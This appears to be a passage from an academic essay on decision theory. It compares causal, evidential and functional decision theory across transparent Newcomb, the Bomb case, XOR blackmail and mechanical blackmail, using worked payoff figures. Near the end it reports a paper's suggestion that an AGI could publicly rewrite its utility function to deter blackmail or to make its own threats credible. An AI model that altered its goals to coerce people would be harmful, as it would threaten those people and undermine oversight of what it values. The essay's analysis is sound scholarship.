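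These figures assume that the predictor foresees the blindfold and forecasts what the agent will do with a full box in front of it, whether or not it can see the box. If she follows Drescher's rule literally, she forecasts what the agent would do on *seeing* a full box, and a blindfold doesn't change that. The EDT agent would still take both boxes if it saw the million, so she leaves the box empty. An agent that knows itself well can tell that its blindfolded choice is no evidence about this forecast, so it takes both boxes and averages $11,000, the same as without the blindfold. A blindfold that the predictor failed to foresee wouldn't help either.

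If the rule is taken literally, the FDT agent is the one that should want the blindfold. It would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, so the predictor fills the box 99% of the time. Blindfolded, it never sees the million and can safely take both boxes, for an average of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. That is $990 more than it gets without the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never assign negative value to information, but this seems to hold only if the predictor forecasts a choice that the agent will actually face.

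Followers of EDT would pay not to look because of what they would themselves do with the information. One could defend them by pointing out that information can also hurt an agent when others react to the agent's having it. A card player whom everyone saw peeking at the deck may find that nobody will bet against him, and he can sensibly wish he hadn't peeked. But he can't do anything about what the others saw, whereas the EDT agent suffers only because of its own response. Yudkowsky and Soares think of information as a tool that an agent can always choose not to use, and a follower of EDT can't make that choice here.

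### A formal model in which EDT leaves the $1,000

Di Lavore and Román (2023) get a different result in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*. They find that EDT still recommends one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, which they call perhaps surprising. Their formalisation uses category theory, a branch of mathematics, to represent decision problems as diagrams of connected random processes.

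Their general method for solving problems appears to explain this. In their diagrams, the agent is a process that takes in an observation and outputs an act. To evaluate an act, they keep only the cases in which the agent performs it, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and average the payoffs. They don't also restrict attention to the cases in which the agent saw a full box. Most agents that take one box saw a full one, and most that take both saw an empty one, so the comparison favours one-boxing, as it does when the box is opaque.

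Under the usual formula for EDT, the agent conditions on its observation as well as its act. Di Lavore and Román seem to have modelled something closer to what MacDermott and colleagues call "updateless EDT", which also one-boxes. Their result doesn't help an EDT agent that already sees the million, but it suggests that the agent's problem comes from updating on what it sees and has little to do with treating acts as evidence.

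### The same problem as the hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 is precisely equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The parts correspond as follows.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|
| The driver forecasts whether the traveller will pay once in town | The predictor forecasts whether the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing the million |
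| The traveller is in town | The agent sees a full box |
| The traveller is still in the desert | The agent sees an empty box |
| Paying the $1,000 fare | Leaving the $1,000 behind |

The payoffs are also the same, except that each outcome is worth $1,000 more in the box version. Taking both boxes therefore costs as much on average as refusing to pay, and one-boxing becomes the better policy at the same predictor accuracy, just over 50%.

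Even so, many people would pay the driver in the hitchhiker case but take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is partly because the hitchhiker case has moral overtones and partly because the two stories draw attention to different things. Readers picture money left on a table in the box story and someone dying of thirst in the desert story. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on how the story is told.

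This conclusion doesn't favour one-boxing. If framing distorts our judgment in one of the two cases, it could just as well be the hitchhiker case, as a defender of CDT would say. We can test this by removing the driver from the story. Suppose an automatic rescue pod scans the faces of stranded travellers and picks up only those who will put $1,000 into a furnace after they arrive safely. The payoffs are the same, but the traveller has nobody to thank or cheat. Burning the money at that point seems about as odd as leaving $1,000 in a transparent box, which suggests that the wish to pay in the original case has a good deal to do with the driver.

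### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a case with much higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted you would take Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behavior again.

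Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent takes Left.

To see why, let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. An agent that always takes Left, whether or not it sees a bomb, almost never finds one there, so its average loss is *D* divided by a trillion trillion. An agent that takes Right whenever it sees a bomb almost always sees one and loses $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

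The result depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. If she were right 99% of the time, Right would be the better policy for anyone who would give up more than $9,900 to avoid burning to death, and FDT agents would pay like everyone else. For an agent that considers burning to death as bad as losing $10 million, Left is the better policy only if she errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

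MacAskill thinks this recommendation is much harder to accept than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He argues that it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that when you are certain of each option's outcome, you should choose the option with the best outcome. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe, and replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

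Bomb is a harder case for FDT than transparent Newcomb. In transparent Newcomb, an FDT agent that leaves the $1,000 usually gets a million dollars, whereas an FDT agent that sees the bomb gets nothing from its policy, because only agents who find Left empty benefit. A closer parallel to Bomb would be a predictor who fills the box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the box *empty*. An FDT agent would find the box full 99% of the time and take both the million and the $1,000. The rest of the time, it would see an empty box, leave the $1,000, and get nothing.

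### Replies to the Bomb case

Abram Demski, who counts himself a supporter of FDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that we should judge a decision by its expected payoff before the agent observes anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent that takes Left does better than one that takes Right. He compares someone who objects to the bomb with a gambler who takes a bet at those odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

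The analogy is only partly convincing. By the time the gambler complains, the dice have fallen and he has no choice left, but the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and walk away. Demski could answer that an agent who would walk away never made the bet. That is true, but it doesn't give the agent who is about to burn a reason not to pay.

Demski also objects to how MacAskill sets up the case. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting agents into it, and that we should then judge agents on how well they deal with the whole process. Almost no agents who would take Left ever see a bomb. If the problem consisted only of a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, an FDT agent would pay. Unlike CDT and EDT agents, FDT agents treat that problem differently from MacAskill's.

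MacAskill doubts that the earlier probabilities should matter at all. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tried both and prefer hummus. Choosing by your old probabilities would apparently mean ordering avocado. Demski replies that this confuses not updating with ignoring what you have learned. Even by your old probabilities, the policy "order whichever one I turn out to like" does better than "order avocado whatever happens", and following it now means ordering hummus. This answer seems right, and it shows why FDT agents behave normally when nobody is predicting them. It doesn't help with the bomb, where the best policy by the earlier probabilities includes taking Left.

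Another commenter asks what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left. The predictor will then almost always predict Left and leave the box empty, so a bomb will be there only if she has made one of her rare mistakes. Her prediction didn't depend on what the real agent does on seeing a bomb, so an FDT agent should pay the $100. FDT leads to Left only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

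But in that case you might be the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that if it is the simulation, it will vanish as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is the real agent, taking Left will kill it. It therefore takes Right. The commenter is discussing updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, which evaluates whole histories of the world and can't give special weight to the person who happens to be "me". The commenter accepts that this makes the theory hard to apply to humans, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way. Somebody else points out that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. The reply is that they made no such commitment and can now see the bomb.

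A third commenter says that you are more likely to be wrong about the predictor, and so should take Right. This doubt may explain much of the horror at FDT's recommendation, since nobody could have good evidence that a predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. If an agent treats burning to death as a loss of $10 million, Right is the better policy once there is a chance of just over one in 100,000 that the bomb is there regardless of what the agent would do. An ideal reasoner can't make this argument, because its beliefs about the predictor are accurate by stipulation.

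Guaranteed Payoffs also applies outside the Bomb case. An agent that sees the million is also certain what each choice will bring, so by this principle it should take both boxes, and the rescued traveller should keep his $1,000. Someone who wants to leave the $1,000 but also avoid the bomb needs another principle to distinguish the cases. They might follow the best policy except when it has led to a very unlikely disaster. The predictor in the Bomb case would foresee this exception and put a bomb in Left almost every time, so they would nearly always have to pay $100. They therefore do worse in terms of policy value, though many people would think avoiding the bomb was worth the $100.

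## XOR blackmail: a letter that makes evidential agents pay

Followers of CDT and EDT both lose in Parfit's hitchhiker and in transparent Newcomb. In XOR blackmail only followers of EDT lose.

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites. If it is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A predictor, who is greedy but known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true. She then forecasts what the owner would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000, and she sends the letter only if one of these is the case:

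- the house has no termites, and the owner will pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and the owner will not pay on receiving the letter

She explains all this in the letter but doesn't say which of the two is true. She didn't put the termites there and won't remove them. The owner gets the letter and has to decide whether to pay.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for a claim that exactly one of two statements is true. In the shorter version in Yudkowsky's *termite dilemma*, the two statements are "you will pay me $1,000" and "your building has termites". Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail because people don't normally use the word that way. The predictor makes no threat, and blackmail with a real threat is a different problem.

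*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) introduced the case as "Evidential Blackmail". The agent is an artificial trader that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost the trader $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the trader's source code sends the message on the same terms and asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average, while a policy of refusing costs $600,000. Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the scandal with termites, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also uses termites.

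### What each policy costs

Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never makes a mistake. Take 10,000 owners who would pay if they received the letter and 10,000 who would refuse.

| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters sent | 9,900, all to sound houses | 100, all to infested houses |
| Money paid to the predictor | $9,900,000 | $0 |
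| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Average cost per owner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

For a single owner, the averages are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The same number of houses have termites in both groups. An owner's policy affects only whether she gets a letter. Payers get one when their house is sound, and they spend an average of $990 each as a result.

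### Reading the letter

Once the letter has come, an owner who follows EDT compares the outcomes she would expect if she pays and if she refuses. The letter is true, so if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. She pays because paying is much better news.

If the evidential agent is an ideal reasoner, she knew before she opened the letter that she would pay. The letter was therefore good news, because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses have no termites. She is almost certain that her house has none when she hands over the $1,000. She pays anyway because, under her decision rule, refusing would mean that the house has termites.

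She would also pay far more than $1,000. Paying any amount below $1,000,000 is better news than having termites, so the predictor could ask for $999,000 and get it from 99% of the owners who follow EDT.

An owner who follows CDT assigns some probability *p* to having termites, given the letter. The house either had termites or didn't before she opened it, so *p* is the same whether or not she pays. Paying costs *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and refusing costs *p* × $1,000,000, so she refuses. Because she knows that she refuses, she can infer from the letter that she has termites. She loses $1,000,000 to the termites but saves the $1,000 payment.

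An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. It supposes that its procedure outputs "pay" on reading the letter, which changes the forecast and the chance of getting a letter but not the chance of termites. Its expected loss is therefore $10,990 if it pays and $10,000 if it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares ask both agents, after they have refused and found termites, what would have happened if they had paid. The FDT agent answers that no letter would have come. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and paying would have left the agent $1,000 poorer. That answer implies that the predictor would have been wrong, although the problem assumes she never is. This mistake does no harm here, because the forecast has no effect on the termites.

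### A predictor who sometimes errs

Yudkowsky and Soares assume a perfect predictor and leave the imperfect case as an exercise. Suppose the predictor always knows whether the house has termites but predicts the owner's response correctly only 99% of the time, whether the owner pays or refuses. She can no longer guarantee that her letter is true, so she sends it when she expects one of the two conditions to hold.

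A payer gets the letter if her house has no termites and the predictor is right about her (0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801), or if it has termites and the predictor is wrong (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If she gets the letter, the chance that her house has termites is 0.0001 / 0.9802, or about 0.01%.

An agent who refuses to pay gets the letter if her house is sound and the predictor wrongly expects her to pay (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099), or if she has termites and the predictor correctly expects her to refuse (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099). The two cases are equally likely, so if she gets the letter, her chance of having termites is 50%.

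A follower of EDT who receives the letter therefore expects to lose about $1,102 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she still pays. But over all owners, payers lose an average of $10,980 and refusers $10,000.

A follower of EDT pays whenever the predictor's accuracy is above roughly 51.3%, since a slight difference in the chance of a million-dollar loss outweighs $1,000. Refusing is the better policy at every level of accuracy, because the forecast has no effect on whether there are termites. In the hitchhiker case, paying became worthwhile once the driver was a little better than a coin toss, because her forecast determined whether the traveller lived.

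### The smoking lesion

Critics of EDT were making this kind of complaint long before anyone devised the letter. David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". The standard example was the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms.

In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. She can't observe the lesion directly.

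If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, a follower of EDT gets the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. She values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid being the sort of person who has the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion doesn't result from a prediction of anyone's choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to distinguish XOR blackmail from Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would gladly commit in advance to one-boxing. In the smoking lesion problem, though, she would see no point in committing never to smoke, however early she could do it, because that would not change her chance of having the lesion. The owner in XOR blackmail likewise has no reason to commit to paying if she receives the letter.

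Ellery Eells's argument about self-knowledge, which came up in connection with Newcomb's problem, applies naturally to the lesion. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices the craving (the "tickle" that gives the *tickle defence* its name) already has evidence that she has the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. She puts her chance of cancer at 99% either way, so smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, and EDT tells her to smoke. In Eells's general version, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires takes the place of the craving.

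Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, proposed another repair, *ratification*. The agent supposes that she has made a decision and asks whether she would still want to carry it out. If she has decided to refrain, that is evidence that she has no lesion, and going back on the decision wouldn't change this evidence. Smoking would then be worth $991,000 and refraining $990,000, so she would rather smoke, and the decision to refrain fails the test. If she has decided to smoke, she probably has the lesion, but smoking is still worth $1,000 more than refraining, so the decision to smoke passes.

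Yudkowsky and Soares admit another reason the smoking lesion problem is a poor counterexample to EDT. If the agent lives among people who follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. To keep the correlation, she has to live among people who choose differently from her, and know neither this nor what she herself wants. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it.

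### Why neither defence helps with the letter

The letter's truth, not a hidden craving she could discover, connects the owner's act to the termites. If she refuses and the letter is true, she has termites. So paying is still better news than refusing, even if she knows everything about her beliefs and desires, including that she will pay.

Ratification fails for the same reason. Suppose she has decided to pay. Going through with it loses her $1,000, but changing her mind would mean, given the letter, that the house has termites, so she sticks to her decision. If she has instead decided to refuse, refusing means the house has termites, while paying would mean a sound house for $1,000, so she changes her mind. Only paying passes the test, so she still makes the mistake.

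Yudkowsky and Soares find only one way to stop her from paying. If she assigned a probability of exactly zero to paying, she couldn't evaluate that option and would have to refuse. But then someone has to find the right answer for her and convince her in advance that she will choose it. They cite James Joyce's objection that a rule that needs such help can't be considered the correct theory of rational choice.

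Both defences failed because the predictor forecasts what the owner finally does. Ratification would work if the predictor forecast only the owner's decision, and owners occasionally acted against their decisions. An owner who had decided to pay would then know from the letter that her house was sound whether or not she paid. She would rather keep the $1,000, so only a decision to refuse would pass the ratification test.

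The tickle defence can work again if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the 99% predictor works from the owner's beliefs and desires, the owner knows them equally well, and the predictor's errors are pure chance. An owner who knows she is a payer then puts her chance of termites at 0.01% whether or not she pays this time. An owner who knows she is a refuser puts it at 50% either way. In both cases refusing saves her $1,000, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that self-knowledge doesn't help at all against their perfect predictor, but it can help against some imperfect ones. The figures of 0.01% and 50% support paying only if the predictor is still accurate given what the owner knows about herself, a condition that also had to hold in Newcomb's problem.

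### Whether deliberation can produce the tickle

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that, by the end of her deliberation, an agent knows herself well enough that she learns nothing new from her act. Skyrms modelled the deliberation and found that it could get stuck. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent starts out unsure what she will do and grows more confident of whichever act currently looks better. While she is undecided, her act is strong evidence about what is in the box, so she leans towards one-boxing. This evidence weakens as she becomes more certain of her choice, so when she is nearly sure of one-boxing, two-boxing starts to look better and she becomes less sure again. She can come to rest where the two acts look equally good, nearly but not completely certain that she will one-box.

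Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating when one-boxing and two-boxing look equally good to her. As long as her act is still correlated with what is in the box, she has more to learn about herself. He therefore lets the correlation keep shrinking at that point. Two-boxing then looks better, and under his assumptions she ends up taking both boxes whatever she was inclined to do at first, though she may lean towards one box for a while.

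The correlation has to get very small, though it doesn't have to vanish. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing looks better as long as it makes a full box more likely by more than 0.1 percentage points. The same threshold applies to the letter, so a follower of EDT pays $1,000 if refusing raises her chance of termites by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Huttegger grants that deliberation doesn't always stop an act from being evidence about the past, because the predictor may know the agent better than she knows herself. He says that an agent acts "with integrity" when her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. If she has learned all she can about herself and her act is still evidence about the past, she must think that something besides these is influencing her, and he regards her as a less than fully effective agent.

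He discusses only Newcomb's problem, but his condition is useful for sorting the letters. If an imperfect predictor sees nothing that the owner can't see, she acts with integrity, the correlation between paying and having no termites fades, and she refuses. But if the letter is certain to be true, her chance of termites is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses, however long she thinks.

A defender of EDT might reply that such an owner can't be acting with integrity, so the failure is hers and not EDT's. This reply is hard to accept in the case of the trader whose source code the researcher has read. Nothing outside the trader's beliefs, goals and rule needs to influence it, and the researcher knows how the calculation comes out. But if those things settle the choice completely, the trader should give the other act a probability of zero, and EDT can't evaluate an act with zero probability. The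 trader then does whatever it was already certain it would do, whether that is paying or refusing. That is somewhat better for EDT than always paying, but it makes the trader's choice depend on its own prior expectation.

Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if being rational includes self-knowledge, but he objected that a decision theory should also guide people who don't know their own minds. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best version of each theory. That answer suits the ideal reasoner, which knows itself about as well as anything could.

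### The cosmic ray problem

Self-knowledge can even make things worse. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she finds out this has happened, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose that she follows EDT and expects to take the $1. Only a cosmic ray could make her take the $100, and she would then lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. She was right about what she would do, and right that people like her who take the $100 need a check-up. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because neither rule treats the choice as affecting whether a ray has struck.

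A follower of EDT who expects to take the $100 also does fine, because for her, taking the $1 would indicate a ray and a loss of $999. Both expectations are self-confirming, so accurate beliefs don't guarantee that she starts with the good one. The tickle defence can't get her out of the bad one. It relies on hidden causes working through beliefs and desires, and a cosmic ray bypasses them. The more certain she is that she takes the $1, the more strongly taking the $100 would indicate that a ray had interfered with her brain. Soares and Fallenstein had already noticed that such an agent, supposing that it takes the best act, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

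I think most evidentialists would say the example is less damaging than the letter, because a movement caused by a cosmic ray is hardly a choice.

They could say that the agent's options are decisions, and that deciding to take the $100 is not evidence of a ray that strikes after the decision. This seems a fair answer if the ray only interferes with carrying out the decision. It fails if the ray changes the decision itself, and it doesn't apply to the owner with the letter, because nothing interferes with her choice.

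### Among people with letters, payers do better

An evidentialist can also defend paying outright. If the predictor is perfect, then among owners who have received a letter, every payer has lost $1,000 and every refuser has lost $1,000,000. An owner holding a letter knows she belongs to one of these groups, and she would rather be in the first.

The figures are correct, and the reply is consistent with the rest of EDT. A follower of EDT always compares people who have seen what she has seen. In Newcomb's problem everybody sees the same thing before choosing, so she compares all the players, and that comparison favours one-boxing.

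But the letter-holders who pay and those who refuse differ because of how the predictor picked them. The payers have a good record because the predictor sends no letter to the 100 payers in every 10,000 whose houses are infested. When those 100 are counted, payers are $990 worse off on average than refusers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls the correlation between paying and a sound house spurious because infestations are equally common whether or not people are willing to pay.

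Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case that challenges this reply more strongly, because the agent himself creates the misleading statistics. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether they will free John (heads) or torture him (tails). Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, with red indicating tails and green indicating heads, and it matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

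He now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his chance of torture is 90%. If he does, he may be in the second round, looking at a red light he bought in the first, so the light is weaker evidence of torture. In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein work out most carefully, one light is bright and the other dim so that John never has the same experience twice, and paying lowers his chance of torture to about 86.7%, so a follower of EDT pays. But the coin landed before any of this, so payers are tortured exactly as often as everyone else, though they see more red lights per torture.

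Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is an even clearer example of EDT managing the news than XOR blackmail, since it needs no exotic predictor and John tampers with the signal directly. They also say the case is plainly immune to the tickle defence. That seems right as long as John is certain that his choices match. If he thought he might slip in only one of the rounds, and knew his own attitudes well, paying now would tell him little about what he did earlier, and the defence might apply. They concede that requiring ratification would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they distrust such requirements because in some problems no act meets them.

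Their case also turns a popular argument for EDT against it. One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" But John gets nothing for his dollar that a non-payer lacks, and the owner gets nothing for her $1,000. An evidentialist can reply by counting only people with red lights or letters, but must then give up the claim that followers of EDT do better overall. Decision theorists disagree about whether overall results are the right test.

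### Choosing before the letter arrives

An evidentialist can instead agree that refusing is better and point out that EDT recommends it if the agent chooses early enough. Before any letter comes, an owner's policy is no evidence about termites, so her chance of having them is 1% whether she plans to pay or to refuse. EDT therefore gives the same expected losses as policy value, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, and she plans to refuse. She would pay up to $990 to bind herself to that plan before the predictor makes its forecast. She would pay as much to have someone throw away her post unopened, just as a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb.

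This is true, but once she reads the letter and updates on it, refusing becomes terrible news, so she drops the plan unless something binds her to it. The predictor forecasts what she will do after reading the letter, and so can foresee this. An owner who first learns of the predictor from the letter never had the chance to bind herself.

She could adopt a rule of always following the policy that EDT would have recommended before she saw anything. She would then refuse to pay, for much the same reason that such an agent leaves the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. Having received the letter and refused, she would know that she almost certainly has termites. This rule still treats her choices as evidence, but it is not EDT as philosophers usually define it, because she must decide without using what the letter tells her.

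## Mechanical blackmail: a threat sent only to those who would pay

In XOR blackmail, paying does nothing about the termites, so a follower of CDT keeps her money. In mechanical blackmail, the threat is real and paying stops it, so followers of both CDT and EDT pay.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she first predicts whether he would pay if he learned that the program was running. She starts it only if she expects him to pay, and it then sends him a letter with her demand.

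Yudkowsky and Soares use these figures. Soares and Fallenstein devised the case and called it "Counterfactual Blackmail". In their version, the victim is an artificial trader and the blackmailer is a researcher who has obtained its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million unless the trader wires $100 million within a day.

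### Why followers of CDT and EDT pay

The program is already running when the letter arrives. From then on, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so an agent that follows CDT pays. An agent that follows EDT also knows the program is running, so it compares the same two costs and pays too.

The blackmailer starts the program because she can work this out in advance. If she predicts perfectly, she never threatens anyone who would refuse. A policy of paying therefore costs $1,000, while refusing costs nothing. The loss is small compared with the hitchhiker's, but the blackmailer could ask for far more, since a follower of either rule would pay any sum below $1,000,000.

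Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, an agent that follows CDT or EDT would spend up to $1,000 to bind itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, but also recommends that an agent pay once it has received the demand.

An FDT agent considers what would follow if its procedure responded to the letter with "refuse." The blackmailer would have predicted this, so the program would almost certainly not be running. The agent therefore expects to lose $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. As in transparent Newcomb, an agent can also refuse without reasoning about logical dependence. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of CDT that refuses because it picks the best policy before taking its observations into account and then acts on that policy.

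### How often the blackmailer can be wrong

Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, but also wrongly threatens a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. A payer always loses $1,000. A refuser loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average. The two are equal when

*e* = 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%

| Share of refusers she threatens | Average loss of a payer | Average loss of a refuser |
|---|---|---|
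| 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

An FDT agent refuses to pay if refusers have a 0.09% chance of being blackmailed anyway, and pays if the chance is 0.11%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the second figure as 0.011%, which must be a mistake. At 0.011%, a refuser would lose only $110 on average, so the agent should still refuse.

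In Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT's advice was the better policy once the driver predicted slightly better than chance. Here the blackmailer has to be right about more than 999 refusers in every 1,000 for refusing to be the better policy, because a victim who refuses risks a million dollars to save $1,000, while the hitchhiker gives up $1,000 to secure something worth a million. The stakes in the Bomb case are lopsided in the same way as the victim's. In XOR blackmail, refusing was the better policy at any accuracy.

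Refusing is better when *e* is below *d* / *D*, where *d* is the demand and *D* is the damage. For Soares and Fallenstein's trader, that threshold is 100 / 150, or about 67%, so it should refuse even if the researcher wrongly threatens 60% of refusers. The threshold falls if the blackmailer overlooks some payers. If a blackmailer who demands $1,000 threatens only half of payers, a payer loses $500 on average, and refusing is better only when *e* is below 0.05%.

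The blackmailer gains $1,000 from each payer and loses $1,000,000 on each refuser she threatens by mistake. If there are as many refusers as payers, she profits only when her error rate *e* is below 0.1%, and at those rates refusing is also the better policy for a victim. If there are nine payers for every refuser, she can profit with an error rate of up to 0.9%. At that rate refusing costs a victim $9,000 on average, so paying $1,000 is better. Refusing is therefore safer where it is already common, because a blackmailer who makes many mistakes there will soon go broke.

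### The refuser who gets the letter

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls FDT's advice in such cases insane. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz doesn't see how this is relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

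One commenter replied that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of whether they would pay. Schwarz accepted this but pointed out that FDT still recommends refusing to pay the $1 if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that means she threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse.

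The natural defence of FDT is to compare the total losses of payers and refusers. At an error rate of 0.09%, 10,000 payers lose a total of $10 million. Among 10,000 refusers, nine lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $9 million, and the other 9,991 never hear from the blackmailer. This is a good reason to want to be a refuser before the blackmailer has made her prediction. It is much less clear that it gives the nine a reason to refuse, since any of them could still save $999,000 by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent will refuse even when it knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it. They say it refuses because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent that makes such decisions.

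Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, but he doesn't think this makes refusing the right choice for someone who already has the letter. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. The objection seems strongest near the threshold, where nine people are ruined so that refusers as a group save an average of $100 each.

Another commenter on Schwarz's post defended FDT by arguing that if the blackmailer can't make mistakes, nobody who would refuse can ever receive the letter, so it makes no sense to ask how badly such a person does. That is correct, but Schwarz had assumed a blackmailer who can make mistakes.

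The LessWrong user dxu suggested instead that the person reading the letter may exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein say something similar, that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is part of the prediction. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Schwarz's argument seems stronger. A victim might have reason to doubt that he is real if the blackmailer ran a detailed simulation of him, but not if she judged him from a page of notes.

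Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the comparison. They often write as if FDT evaluates refusing by what would happen if the agent refused. But an agent can refuse only if it faces a demand, and FDT gives refusing a high value because of situations in which nobody makes a demand. Schwarz recommends that they ask only what would happen if FDT recommended refusing. This wouldn't change FDT's advice, but it would make clear that FDT can recommend an act because of situations in which nobody performs it.

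### A victim who hates giving in

Schwarz prefers to protect the agent by changing what it wants. A proud victim who would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit will refuse even if he follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the same suggestion for an artificial general intelligence, which could deter blackmailers by publicly changing its goals so that it strongly disliked giving in. The change has to be public because it works only if potential blackmailers believe in it. The paper adds that such an agent could also become a better blackmailer by changing its goals to make its threats credible.

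Refusing becomes the better act only if avoiding submission is worth more than $999,000 to the victim, so his pride must be far stronger than the hitchhiker's honesty had to be. Pride is also less flexible than FDT. A victim with a fixed hatred of giving in will refuse as readily at an error rate of 1% as at 0.01%, and at 1% he will lose more money on average than if he paid.

The commenter who raised the point about small demands objected that adding pride to an agent's goals confuses goals with strategies. This seems right if we want to know which decision rule best serves an agent that cares only about money. Schwarz is asking the more practical question of how to design a successful agent for a world like ours. He says he would build one that followed CDT and cared about what happened to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost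 never arise.

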